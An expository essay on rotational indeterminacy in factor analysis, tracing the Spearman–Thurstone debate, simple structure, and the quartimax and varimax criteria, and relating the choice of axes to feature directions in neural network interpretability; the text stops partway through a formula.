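# Rotation in factor analysis and the choice of axes for neural network features

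## How factor analysis works and why its axes can be turned

Factor analysis is a statistical method that accounts for the correlations among many measurements with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century for mental tests. Students who do well on one test tend to do well on others, possibly because the scores all depend on one or two abilities that nobody can measure directly. Researchers in economics, biology and finance now use it too.

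An analyst who has found a set of factors that fits the data can rotate, or turn, the factors' axes to produce infinitely many other sets that fit exactly as well. Two psychologists can therefore agree on every correlation and on the number of factors but still disagree about whether students have a general intelligence or separate abilities for words and numbers.

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they study neural networks. For each input, a layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, and researchers look for directions in the space of such lists that stand for recognisable properties of the input. They too have to ask whether the directions they settle on are properties of the network or only results of how they chose them.

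### The factor model

Take a large group of students who each sit six tests, three on words and three on numbers. For one student the model is

x = Lf + e

Here x lists the student's six test scores, and f lists the student's values on the factors, called factor scores. L is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor. Its entries, the loadings, are the weights of each factor in each test. The last term, e, is the part of each score that does not come from the common factors, and its variance for a given test is that test's unique variance. Thurstone (1934), in his address *The Vectors of Mind*, divided this remainder into chance error and an ability specific to the one test. He called the part of a test's variance that comes from the common factors its communality.

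Analysts usually put the test scores and the factors on a standard scale, with mean zero and variance one. As Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, a textbook chapter, points out, this costs nothing, and the assumptions that could turn out false are the ones about correlation. The factors do not correlate with one another, and the remainders correlate neither with the factors nor among themselves. Two tests can then correlate only through factors they share. To get the predicted correlation, multiply the two tests' loadings on the first factor, do the same for the second, and add. For the whole battery the predicted correlations are

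LL′ + Ψ

where the prime marks a transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) and Ψ is a table with the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor scores have dropped out. An analyst can estimate the loadings without knowing any student's abilities.

Researchers name factors by looking at the columns of L. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) gives the example of several questionnaire items about anxiety that load heavily on one factor, which a researcher may then call an anxiety factor. Naming is easiest when each factor has its own set of items and few items load on two factors.

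Suppose each verbal test in the battery of six loads 0.7 on the first factor and 0.4 on the second, and each number test loads 0.4 on the first and 0.7 on the second. Two verbal tests should then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65, and so should two number tests. A verbal test and a number test should correlate at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each test has a communality of 0.65 and a unique variance of 0.35. A psychologist would probably call the factors verbal and numerical ability, and say that every test needs some of both.

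### Turning the axes

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that R times its own transpose gives the identity matrix, the matrix that changes nothing. Rotations are the standard example. Since RR′ does nothing, anyone may insert it into the model:

Lf = L(RR′)f = (LR)(R′f)

The result is a new table of loadings, LR, and new factor scores, R′f. The new factors still have variance one and are still uncorrelated. The predicted correlations are unchanged, because (LR)(LR)′ + Ψ = LRR′L′ + Ψ = LL′ + Ψ. Each student's predicted scores are also unchanged.

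In the six-test example, a turn of 45 degrees replaces the two factors with their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of two. The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, and here the second axis points towards the verbal tests. The verbal tests now load 0.78 on the first factor and 0.21 on the second, and the number tests load 0.78 and −0.21. The first factor contributes equally to all six tests, so it looks like general ability, while the second is a contrast that raises verbal scores and lowers number scores. Squaring the unrounded loadings gives 0.605 and 0.045. Their sum is 0.65, the correlation between tests in the same group, and their difference is 0.56, the correlation between tests in different groups.

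| | Original axes | Turned by 45 degrees | First axis through the verbal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.81, 0 |
| Each number test | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.78, −0.21 | 0.69, 0.41 |
| Correlation within a group | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correlation across groups | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last column shows a third version, in which the verbal tests measure only one factor and the number tests measure that factor plus something extra.

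Turning the axes changes how a person is described but not her expected scores. Suppose a student stands one standard deviation above the average on the first original factor and one below it on the second. Her expected score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on each verbal test and −0.3 on each number test. On the turned axes, her general ability is zero, which is the average, and her contrast score is 1.41, which gives the same expected scores of 0.3 and −0.3. A school counsellor using the first table would tell her that she has one strong ability and one weak one, but using the second would call her an average student who is better with words than with numbers.

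Testing more students would not settle the choice of axes, because the argument concerns the true correlations in the population, not estimates from a sample. Assuming that the factors are Gaussian does not help either. Shalizi notes that independent Gaussian factors remain independent and Gaussian after a rotation, and that the likelihood of the data depends on the loadings only through LL′. He asks how anyone can then interpret the factors. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply that the axes can be identified when the factors are not Gaussian.

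The amount of freedom grows with the number of factors. A k-by-k matrix has k² entries. Requiring the factors to keep unit variance and stay uncorrelated imposes k(k+1)/2 constraints, which leaves k(k−1)/2 free parameters, according to *A factor mixture analysis model for multivariate binary data* (2010). Two factors leave one free angle. Five factors, the number Thurstone found sufficient for the correlations among sixty adjectives describing personality, leave ten. Letting the factors correlate, which is called oblique rotation, gives the analyst more freedom still.

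One way to remove this freedom is to restrict the loadings. Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes (2023), in *When it counts*, credit the statisticians Anderson and Rubin with the result that uncorrelated factors need at least k(k−1)/2 restrictions, and describe the most popular set, which puts zeros in the upper right triangle of L. With two factors, this sets the first test's loading on the second factor to zero. If a verbal test comes first, the result is the last column of the table above. If a number test comes first, the number tests become the pure ones and the verbal tests also need the second factor. The rule therefore gives a unique answer, but one that depends on the order of the tests. The strict version of the rule also fails in this example because it requires a nonzero loading for the second test on the second factor, which is impossible when the first two tests have identical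 loadings. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues propose a looser rule that covers such cases and makes the loadings unique in more situations, though this kind of uniqueness only makes computation easier and isn't evidence that the factors are real.

### What the correlations do settle

Rotation moves the axes without changing how the traits relate to one another. Thurstone explained this by picturing each personality trait as a point on the surface of a ball. The correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between their points, measured from the centre, so traits that go together lie close together and unrelated traits lie ninety degrees apart. The correlations determine these angles and how many dimensions the ball needs, but not where to draw the axes through it.

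The six tests can be drawn as arrows on a flat sheet of paper, each with length 0.81, the square root of the test's communality. The three verbal arrows lie on top of one another, and so do the three number arrows, about 30.5 degrees away. Every column of the table describes this same drawing. Thurstone concluded in 1934 that "the location of the axes is arbitrary" and that factors had, to that extent, no fundamental psychological meaning. He advised psychologists to study the clusters of tests, because rotation doesn't change the angles between clusters. In the example, axes drawn through both clusters would have to be oblique rather than at right angles, and would represent two abilities with a correlation of 0.86. He soon went further and argued for simple structure, a loading table with most entries near zero.

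Shalizi's online notes, *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), describe factor analysis geometrically. In a space with one dimension per test, the part of the scores that comes from the factors lies on a flat surface. The data determine that surface and how the students spread out on it. The factors are a coordinate system laid over the surface. A researcher may have good outside reasons to prefer one system, but in Shalizi's view the observed scores give no basis for choosing.

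So far we have assumed that the communalities are known, which is not always the case. Anderson and Rubin treated separating shared from unique variance as the first step and rotation as the second, and Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues complain that much of the literature skips straight to the second. For the six tests, the correlations are enough to determine the communalities. Within the verbal group, multiplying two of the correlations and dividing by the third gives the communality, 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.65 = 0.65. If there were only two number tests, they would have only one correlation between them, and infinitely many splits between shared and unique variance would fit.

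### Principal components as one choice of axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older relative of factor analysis that does produce a definite set of axes. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. PCA has no term for unique variance and does not model how the data arose, and Shalizi calls it purely algebraic.

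Applied to the six tests, PCA gives a first component that weights every test equally and accounts for 66 per cent of the total variance. The second component contrasts the verbal tests with the number tests and accounts for 10 per cent. These are the general factor and the contrast again. This is not evidence for the middle column of the table, because the variance rule would produce a general component from any battery of this kind. *Factor Models in Statistics* explains that when all the correlations are positive, a theorem of linear algebra guarantees a leading axis with positive weights on every test. The exact position of the axis also depends on which tests are included. If the same students took six verbal tests instead of three, the first component would give each verbal test about 5 per cent more weight than each number test.

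The variance rule is optional. Chen and Rohe (2020), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, observe that if an analyst asks for the best two components together, rather than the best one and then the next best, the answer is a plane, and every rotation of the axes within it explains the same total variance. Rotating the example's two components by 45 degrees turns them into the plain sum of the verbal tests and the plain sum of the number tests, each with 38 per cent of the variance, and the total stays at 77 per cent. This rotation gives pure verbal and number axes, rather than the earlier loadings of 0.7 and 0.4, because components keep their own variances, while factors all have variance one. The two sums are correlated, at 0.73, unlike the original components, but most people would find them easier to explain than a general component and a contrast.

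### Activations, features and bases

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the idea that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. These directions are called features. If an input has several of these properties, its activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the property is present. This is the factor model without the remainder e, with feature strengths in place of factor scores and feature directions in place of the columns of L.

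A basis is a set of axes for writing down a vector's coordinates, and changing it does not always change a network's outputs. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M and multiply the next weights by the inverse of M, the model's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now means something else.

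This closely resembles the insertion of RR′, except that a factor analyst keeps the tests as they are and turns the hidden axes, while Elhage and colleagues change the measured coordinates themselves. A vocabulary test is still a vocabulary test after the factors are turned, but the seventh coordinate of a word vector may have had no meaning to begin with. In other layers, the network's design singles out certain axes, which form a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask what a single coordinate there responds to.

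Different fields also use different names for the hidden variables behind data, which makes it harder for readers to move between them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts.

| | Factor analysis of tests | Study of network activations |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A student | An input, such as an image or a word in a text |
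| One measurement | The score on one test | One coordinate of the activation |
| Hidden variable | Factor | Feature |
| Its value for one case | Factor score | Strength of the feature for that input |
| Its link to the measurements | Column of loadings | Direction in activation space |
| What remains | Unique variance of each test | Whatever the features fail to reproduce |
| How many | Fewer factors than tests | Often more features than coordinates |
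| What should be mostly zero | The loadings | The feature strengths |

The row on numbers shows a real difference, because rotating a space's axes cannot produce more directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers look for these larger sets with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

### Two places for the zeros

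The last row of the table matters as much, because both fields describe their aim as sparsity, meaning mostly zeros. In a passage that Rohe and Zeng quote from his 1947 book, Thurstone wanted every test, which had its own row in the table of loadings, to have as few nonzero loadings as possible. A vocabulary test should not require arithmetic or a good sense of space, so its row should have few nonzero loadings. Sturma, in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, traces the same idea to a 1931 paper by Thurstone. The idea doesn't assume that students lack abilities, and every student may have some amount of every factor.

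A sparse code for activations has its zeros in the feature strengths rather than in the feature directions. As Klindt and colleagues remark, any one image contains few of the objects that images can contain, so nearly all the feature strengths for that image should be zero. The direction for "elephant" can still be nonzero in every coordinate of the activation. *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008) treats finding sparse strengths and finding sparse directions as variants of one problem, in which a data table is the product of two smaller tables and the analyst decides which of them should be sparse. Chen and Rohe switch between the variants by transposing the data table before running their algorithm.

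Rohe and Zeng restate Thurstone's rules and illustrate them with newspaper articles, so the rows are articles instead of tests. They therefore apply his rules to scores rather than loadings. This switch is so easy to make that a reader can miss it.

The two kinds of sparsity also require different evidence. In one hypothetical school, every student differs from the average on only one of the two original factors, half of them on the first and half on the second, by 1.41 standard deviations up or down. In another, every student differs on both factors by exactly one standard deviation, in all four combinations of up and down. The factors have variance one and are uncorrelated in both schools, so both produce the same table of test correlations, 0.65 within groups and 0.56 across. Scores in the first school are sparse on the original axes, while those in the second are sparse only after a turn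 of 45 degrees, when each student has either a general score or a contrast score but never both. A plot of the individual students would reveal this difference, which the correlations cannot, if the tests were accurate enough for the pattern to show through the noise.

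## Mental tests in the 1930s: one general ability or several

Psychologists first argued over axes because they disagreed about intelligence. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, thought one general ability contributes to success in every mental task. Louis Leon Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, thought people have several distinct abilities. Both men based their arguments on tables of correlations between tests. Rotating the axes does not change those correlations, so neither could use the tables to refute the other.

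### Spearman's general factor

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical talent, and in telling apart two tones of nearly equal pitch. He obtained these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
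| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

The correlations are all positive, and they fall into an order that Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else, and along almost any row the values shrink from left to right. The one clear exception is mathematics, which correlates more strongly with music than with pitch.

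A single factor would produce a table like this. If two subjects share only one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it, so the rows of the table should be proportional to one another. We can check this on four subjects at a time. The classics–mathematics correlation times the French–music correlation is 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40, which is close to the classics–music correlation times the French–mathematics correlation, 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. The difference between two such products is called a tetrad difference, and Spearman's school came to test whether one factor was enough by checking whether the tetrad differences were close to zero.

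Spearman also tested whether musical ability and school performance depend on the same thing. Pitch discrimination and musical talent correlated at 0.40, the four school subjects correlated with one another at an average of 0.71, and the two sets correlated at 0.56. Measurement errors pull observed correlations towards zero, so he divided 0.56 by the square root of 0.40 × 0.71 and reported a corrected correlation of 1.04. Another formula gave 0.96. He took the mean, 1.00, and concluded that what the two musical measures have in common is exactly what the school subjects have in common. But a true correlation cannot exceed 1, and the pitch figures come from only 22 pupils, so the 1.00 deserves less trust than he gave it.

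He allowed for exceptions. Very similar tasks could have more in common than the general function, as two exercises in Latin share something that exercises in French do not. He also wrote of a common function "(or group of Functions)" and said that the law needed far more evidence. He later called the general function g.

### Thurstone's several factors

In *The Vectors of Mind*, an address he gave in 1933 and published in 1934, Thurstone accepted that mental tests correlate positively and that one may therefore speak of a factor common to them all, but he objected to how Spearman's school identified it. A battery passes the tetrad test only if its tests share a general ability and no two of them share anything else, such as fast handwriting or a large vocabulary. Most batteries failed, and an investigator could then remove the tests responsible until the rest passed. But two people who did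 this might end up with different batteries, each with its own "g".

This can happen with the six verbal and number tests of the earlier example. The full battery fails the tetrad test because 0.65 × 0.65 is well above 0.56 × 0.56. If we keep the three verbal tests and only one number test, every tetrad difference is exactly zero, and the single factor is verbal ability. If we keep the three number tests and one verbal test, the differences are also zero, but the single factor is numerical ability. In either case, the factor would look general to the person who chose the tests.

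Thurstone analyzed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman's theory of a general ability, g. Another psychologist, Stephenson, had calculated all of their roughly fifteen thousand tetrad differences. Thurstone needed two factors to explain the results, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had taken the perceptual cluster as g and treated what was left over as verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would have been just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and explain the remainder by a special perceptual ability.

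Spearman's model had a single axis, so the problem of rotation didn't arise. With two or more factors, Thurstone had to choose where to place the axes. An axis through the middle of the tests gives a general factor, but the remaining factors then have some negative loadings, as when one factor contrasts verbal tests with number tests. Thurstone found negative abilities hard to make sense of, so he preferred axes along the edges of the bundle of tests, where the loadings could all be positive or zero. He thought the central axis might do for rough description but would represent a "fictitious central intellective factor". He expected the edge axes to correspond to independent genetic elements, although he had no genetic data.

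In 1938 Thurstone published *Primary Mental Abilities*, a monograph applying his method to more than fifty tests taken by about 240 college students. He named seven main factors, none of them a general factor: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. A British reviewer at the time welcomed the monograph as the first large experiment done with these methods, and remarked that only readers who knew matrix algebra could follow Thurstone's earlier book. The review was reprinted under the monograph's title as Thurstone (1973), *Primary Mental Abilities*.

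Spearman reanalyzed the same correlations in 1939 and found a general factor. The two men could reach different results without either making an arithmetic mistake, because central axes and edge axes fit the correlations equally well when the number of factors is the same.

### Five rules and a picture

Thurstone needed a reason to prefer one set of axes over the rest, and he found it in simple structure, the loading table with most entries near zero. Rohe and Zeng reprint the five rules from his 1947 book. In plain words, for a battery with k factors, they are:

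1. Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has its own set of at least k tests that do not load on it, and these tests differ enough from one another to fix the position of the axes.
3. For any two factors, several tests load on one and not on the other.
4. With about four factors or more, a large share of the tests load on neither of any two.
5. Few tests load on both of any two factors.

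In the second rule, Thurstone mistakenly asked for k linearly independent tests, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Rohe and Zeng note that tests with no loading on a factor lie in a space of only k − 1 dimensions, so at most k − 1 of them can be linearly independent.

He relied more on plots than on counting zeros. For each pair of factors, he plotted every test as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates. If the rules hold, most of the points lie along two lines from the origin, which he called radial streaks. Many others lie at or near the origin, and only a few lie elsewhere. Five factors require ten plots. When all of them showed this pattern, he called the structure "compelling", and he wrote that he had never tried to interpret a factorial result without first inspecting the diagrams.

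An analyst had to turn the axes by hand, plot by plot, until they ran along the streaks of points. Thurstone (1954), in *An analytical method for simple structure*, admitted that this was tedious and took a skill that many otherwise competent students could not master. Two analysts looking at the same plots might also stop in different places, which is a weakness in a method for settling disputes.

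Thurstone did not believe that every battery of tests has a simple structure. His book includes a diagram of points spread evenly inside a circle, and he warned that such a figure leaves one unconvinced wherever the axes go, "unless an interpretation can be found that seems right". He thought that such random configurations seldom have a clear interpretation, though they are physically possible. His exception is generous, however, because a psychologist with a theory to defend can usually find an interpretation that seems right to him.

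Thurstone also could not prove that a simple structure, once found, was the only one. He wrote that his five criteria were probably sufficient for uniqueness, but that someone still had to work out the necessary and sufficient conditions. He was surprised by "a storm of protest from the statisticians" over an idea he considered simple and plausible. Spearman and many others objected that all rotations fit the data equally well, so the data could not support a preference for zeros. Rohe and Zeng have since defended him by treating the streaks as a sign of non-Gaussian factors, whose axes can be identified, but Thurstone did not make that argument.

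### Keeping a factor's meaning when the tests change

Thurstone hoped that simple structure would give a test the same loadings in every battery that involved the same common factors, as well as making the table of loadings easy to read. A psychologist in Glasgow could then compare her verbal factor with one found in Chicago, even if the two batteries had only some tests in common.

The six-test example shows his aim. Suppose the same students take three more verbal tests just like the first three. One analyst puts the first axis through the average of all the tests and the second at right angles to it. Another draws an oblique axis through each cluster.

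| | Three verbal and three number tests | Six verbal and three number tests |
|---|---|---|
| First axis through the average: verbal test | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.14 |
| First axis through the average: number test | 0.78, −0.21 | 0.76, −0.28 |
| An axis through each cluster: verbal test | 0.81, 0 | 0.81, 0 |
| An axis through each cluster: number test | 0, 0.81 | 0, 0.81 |

The number tests and the students haven't changed, but on the first analyst's axes the number tests are now less general and more strongly opposed to the verbal tests. The second analyst's loadings stay the same. This is a good argument for the second analyst's axes if the goal is to build up knowledge over many studies, but it assumes that the new tests fall into the old clusters, which real tests do only roughly. Stability also doesn't show that the axes are right, since a misleading pair could be just as stable.

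In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) acknowledged that some factors would not reappear in the next study. If a particularly skilled examiner gives part of a battery of tests to part of the group, those tests may share a factor, and the investigator will find nothing psychological that they have in common. A fire drill or a misread time limit could have the same effect. In one study, a factor linked the tests that the examiners had shown with a projector, and nobody could tell whether it reflected a mental function or only the students' motivation. Thurstone called such factors incidental. Something real had produced the differences in scores, so he did not consider the factors artifacts. He advised researchers to leave unclear factors uninterpreted and to test their interpretations of the others on new tests and new groups of people.

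### The charge that simplicity is arbitrary

The factor model gives no mathematical reason to prefer zero loadings, and the psychologist Suitbert Ertel considers the preference harmful. In *Factor Analysis*, Ertel (2013) argues that analysts are right to want few factors but wrong to seek simplicity in rotation too. Dropping a factor makes a model more economical, but rotating the axes so that each test loads on fewer factors changes neither the number of factors nor the fit. If a performance has several causes, this kind of rotation hides them.

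Ertel takes an example from a textbook by Überla. Ninety men had their systolic and diastolic blood pressure measured six times in half an hour, giving twelve variables. Before rotation, the first factor is overall blood pressure, and a smaller second factor separates the systolic readings from the diastolic ones. Rotation to simple structure replaces these with one systolic and one diastolic factor, which Überla considered the only sensible solution. Ertel replies that a man has one blood pressure, which doctors read at two moments of the heartbeat and which drugs treat as a whole. He thinks the smaller factor makes sense too, because systolic readings generally react somewhat more to outside influences.

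The physiology makes Ertel's reading of this case plausible, but someone who had only the twelve columns of numbers could not have known the physiology. Ertel's remedy, a rotation called Varimin, lets each variable load on as many factors as the data permit. This favors complexity, which is also a preference, and an analyst who doesn't already know the causes has no more reason to expect complexity than simplicity.

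The example exposes a weakness in the search for zeros. When measurements fall into two tight groups, anyone can draw an oblique axis through each group and get a table with many loadings near zero, whatever caused the grouping. The six tests have a simple structure for this reason alone. A simple structure is better evidence when a battery contains many different tests and few of them fall between the axes, although any of them could have.

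### Correlated abilities and a second level

The two sides moved closer together once Thurstone let his factors correlate. In 1934 he had treated oblique axes as a temporary measure until psychologists found the independent genetic elements. Ten years later he accepted correlated primary factors as a normal result and asked why they correlated. He proposed treating the factors as if they were tests and analysing the correlations among them. A factor found in this second analysis is called a second-order factor.

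In the six-test example, each test loads 0.81 on its own factor, verbal or numerical, and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.86. One general ability could explain that correlation if each factor loads 0.93 on it, since 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.86. Every test then depends on the general ability with a weight of 0.81 × 0.93 = 0.75, and on the remaining part of its own group's ability with a weight of 0.30. These weights reproduce the original table, with a correlation of 0.75² = 0.56 across groups and 0.75² + 0.30² = 0.65 within a group. Spearman could therefore describe the students by a large general factor plus small verbal and numerical factors, and Thurstone by two closely related abilities, with either description convertible into the other.

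The equal split is an assumption here, because two factors have only one correlation between them, and any two loadings whose product is 0.86 would explain it. Thurstone therefore wanted at least four primary factors for his demonstration. He drew 32 trapezoids, each determined by four lengths, and used sixteen measurements of each as its "test scores". The analysis recovered the four lengths as correlated factors. These loaded between 0.45 and 0.73 on a single second-order factor, which accounted for nearly all of the correlation among them. Thurstone interpreted the second-order factor as size.

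Size appeared as a factor because the trapezoids he had made tended to be large in the other directions if they were large in one. He explained that if he had chosen the four lengths independently and at random, the primary factors would have been uncorrelated and there would have been no second-order factor.

Ertel finds the procedure roundabout, since rotation to simple structure makes g disappear and analysts then have to work to rebuild it. The trapezoids suggest why the extra work may be worthwhile. An axis through the middle of a battery has positive loadings on every test even if the tests measure two unrelated abilities, as long as each test measures one of them positively. A second-order factor appears only if the abilities themselves are correlated, which is what someone who believes in general intelligence needs to show.

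Thurstone warned that even then, the correlation may come from selecting subjects in a way that links their abilities, in which case a general factor matters no more than the selection does. He thought researchers were obliged to look for a deeper cause only if the same pattern turned up in several groups chosen in different ways. By 1943 there was some evidence that a general factor did appear in different groups. Thurstone and his wife Thelma had found one in eighth-grade children, and *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) then found one in the scores of 170 first-year engineering students, alongside reasoning, verbal and, tentatively, memory factors.

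Engineering students and eighth-graders differ enough that selection is a less likely explanation, though these are only two groups. Thurstone hoped that second-order factors would reconcile his theory with Spearman's and with that of Godfrey Thomson, who, according to *A gaggle of g's*, regarded the general factor as "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". By then Thurstone no longer had to deny that a general factor could be found, but finding one in many groups would still not show whether it was a single ability.

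## Kaiser's varimax: choosing a rotation by formula

Browne (2001) writes in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that rotating axes by hand took weeks or even months, and that at each step an analyst could use what he knew about the tests to choose the next turn. The American psychologist Henry Kaiser called subjective rotation from graphs scientific "nonsense" in a 1960 paper, quoted in a Psychometrika commentary on his work, and blamed it for factor analysis's bad name among mathematicians.

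The alternative is a rotation criterion, a formula that scores every rotation for simplicity. Two people who apply the same formula to the same loadings should get the same axes. Thurstone had tried this in 1935. His formula multiplied each test's squared loadings together and added up the products, so it reached its minimum, zero, when every test had a zero loading on at least one factor. According to Browne, Thurstone's procedure for minimising it did not work, and the formula had little influence at the time.

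### Quartimax

The first workable criterion came from the psychologist J. B. Carroll in 1953. For each test, he multiplied the squared loading on one factor by the squared loading on another, did this for every pair of factors, and looked for the rotation that made the total smallest. By the end of 1954, Saunders, Ferguson, and the pair Neuhaus and Wrigley had independently published criteria of their own. All of them lead to the same orthogonal rotation, the one that maximises

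Q = Σᵢ Σᵣ λᵢᵣ⁴

where λᵢᵣ is the loading of test i on factor r. In words, raise every loading in the table to the fourth power and add them all up. Neuhaus and Wrigley called this quartimax.

A rotation doesn't change a test's communality, the sum of its squared loadings, only how it is divided among the factors. Fourth powers measure simplicity because their sum is largest when one factor accounts for all of the communality. A test with communality 0.65 contributes 0.65² = 0.42 to Q if one factor accounts for all of it, but only 0.21 if two factors account for half each.

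The four versions agree because of an identity that Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, set out. For two factors it is

(λ₁² + λ₂²)² = λ₁⁴ + λ₂⁴ + 2λ₁²λ₂²

The left side is the squared communality, which stays fixed. A rotation that increases the sum of the fourth powers therefore decreases the sum of Carroll's products, so maximising the first is the same as minimising the second. This holds for any number of factors as long as the axes stay at right angles. With oblique axes the left side is no longer fixed, and the two criteria are no longer equivalent.

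The authors had different reasons for their formulas. Ferguson compared parsimony in a factor table to entropy in physics and to information in communication theory, and thought this comparison also justified the other solutions. The four formulas agree for algebraic reasons that would hold even if quartimax were a bad measure of simplicity, so their independent discovery doesn't show that it is the right one.

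### Simple rows and simple columns

Kaiser thought it was a bad measure, or at least incomplete. He showed that quartimax is equivalent to taking the variance of the squared loadings in each row of the table and adding up these variances. It simplifies the description of each test but doesn't take into account the columns, which describe the factors. Crawford and Ferguson point out that Q stays the same if we reorder the numbers within a row. The formula therefore doesn't prevent the large loadings from all ending up in the same column, which would make that column a general factor.

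This happens with real tests. In *Application of the Quartimax Method of Rotation to Thurstone's Primary Mental Abilities*, Wrigley, Saunders and Neuhaus (1958) applied quartimax to the battery in which Thurstone had found seven main factors and no general one. Their result agreed reasonably well with his, but the main difference was a general factor. Their result agreed more closely with those of Holzinger and Harman and of Eysenck, who had used other methods on the same correlations.

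Kaiser's remedy was to take the variances down the columns instead. In Kaiser (1958), *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, the score for n tests is

V = Σᵣ [ (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢᵣ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ λᵢᵣ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor r. It is large if some tests load heavily on the factor and others hardly at all, and zero if every test loads on it equally, so a perfectly even general factor adds nothing to the criterion. John Caffrey, who wrote the first computer program for the criterion, suggested the name varimax.

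Multiplying V by n shows how the two criteria are related:

nV = Q − (1/n) Σᵣ (Σᵢ λᵢᵣ²)²

A factor's variance is the sum of its squared loadings. The last term squares each factor's variance and adds up the results. The variances have a fixed sum, so this term is smallest when they are all equal. Varimax is thus quartimax with a penalty for unequal factor variances.

Crawford and Ferguson compared the criteria on 24 psychological tests with four factors, for which Harman had published a well-known rotation by hand.

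| | By hand | Quartimax | Varimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and smallest factor variance | 3.43 and 2.36 | 6.25 and 1.32 | 3.50 and 2.36 |
| Loadings below 0.20 on each factor | 11, 11, 9, 10 | 0, 18, 18, 15 | 14, 5, 14, 9 |
| Loadings below 0.20 in all | 41 | 51 | 42 |

Quartimax produces the most small loadings, 51 out of 96, so it is best if simple structure just means as many near-zeros as possible. But none of the 51 are on the first factor, which breaks Thurstone's second rule, that every factor should have its own set of tests that do not load on it. Varimax comes much closer to the rotation done by hand. That agreement is weaker evidence for varimax than it looks, because an analyst who rotates by hand towards simple structure is also trying to avoid a general factor.

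### Giving each test an equal say

Kaiser found a second bias in one of his own examples, where even varimax gave factors of quite different sizes. He traced it to the communalities. Both criteria use fourth powers of the loadings, so a test's influence on the rotation grows with the square of its communality, and a test with communality 0.6 counts four times as much as one with 0.3. Kaiser saw no rational basis for choosing among weighting schemes, so he weighted all tests equally, which he called an "agnostic confession of ignorance". The analyst divides each test's loadings by the square root of its communality, rotates, and then multiplies the new loadings by the same square root. This is normal varimax, the usual version today. Raw varimax omits this scaling.

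The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose the three number tests in the six-test example are noisier, with a communality of 0.325 instead of 0.65, so that they load 0.28 on the first factor and 0.49 on the second. Normal varimax leaves the axes where they were, but raw varimax turns them about 15 degrees towards the verbal tests, which carry more weight, so each number test loads 0.40 on the first factor and 0.41 on the second. An analyst would conclude that the number tests measure verbal and numerical ability about equally, although only the amount of noise has changed.

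Equal weights also have a drawback. The factors explain only 5% of the variance of a test with a communality of 0.05, and sampling error can easily change the direction of its loadings, but normal varimax gives it the same weight as the test with the highest communality.

### The best angle for two factors

With two factors there is only one angle to choose, and a formula gives the best one. Suppose a test loads x on the first factor and y on the second. Define

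u = x² − y² and v = 2xy

so that u is positive if the test belongs more to the first factor and negative if it belongs more to the second. After a turn of the axes through an angle θ, the new loadings are x cos θ + y sin θ and −x sin θ + y cos θ. Squaring them and subtracting gives the new value of u:

u(θ) = u cos 2θ + v sin 2θ

If h² is the test's communality, its squared loadings are (h² + u)/2 and (h² − u)/2, and its fourth powers add up to (h⁴ + u²)/2. Rotation does not change h, so quartimax maximizes the sum of u(θ)² over the tests. Varimax maximizes the sum of the two column variances, which equals half the variance of h² plus half the variance of u(θ). The variance of h² is fixed, so varimax maximizes the variance of u(θ).

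The two criteria therefore differ only in whether we subtract the mean of u before squaring. If there is a general factor, u is large and positive for every test. This gives a high quartimax score, because the mean square of u is high, but a low varimax score, because u hardly varies from test to test.

Squaring u(θ) produces terms in 4θ. Clarkson and Jennrich (1988), in *Quartic Rotation Criteria and Algorithms*, write either criterion as

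c + a cos 4θ + b sin 4θ

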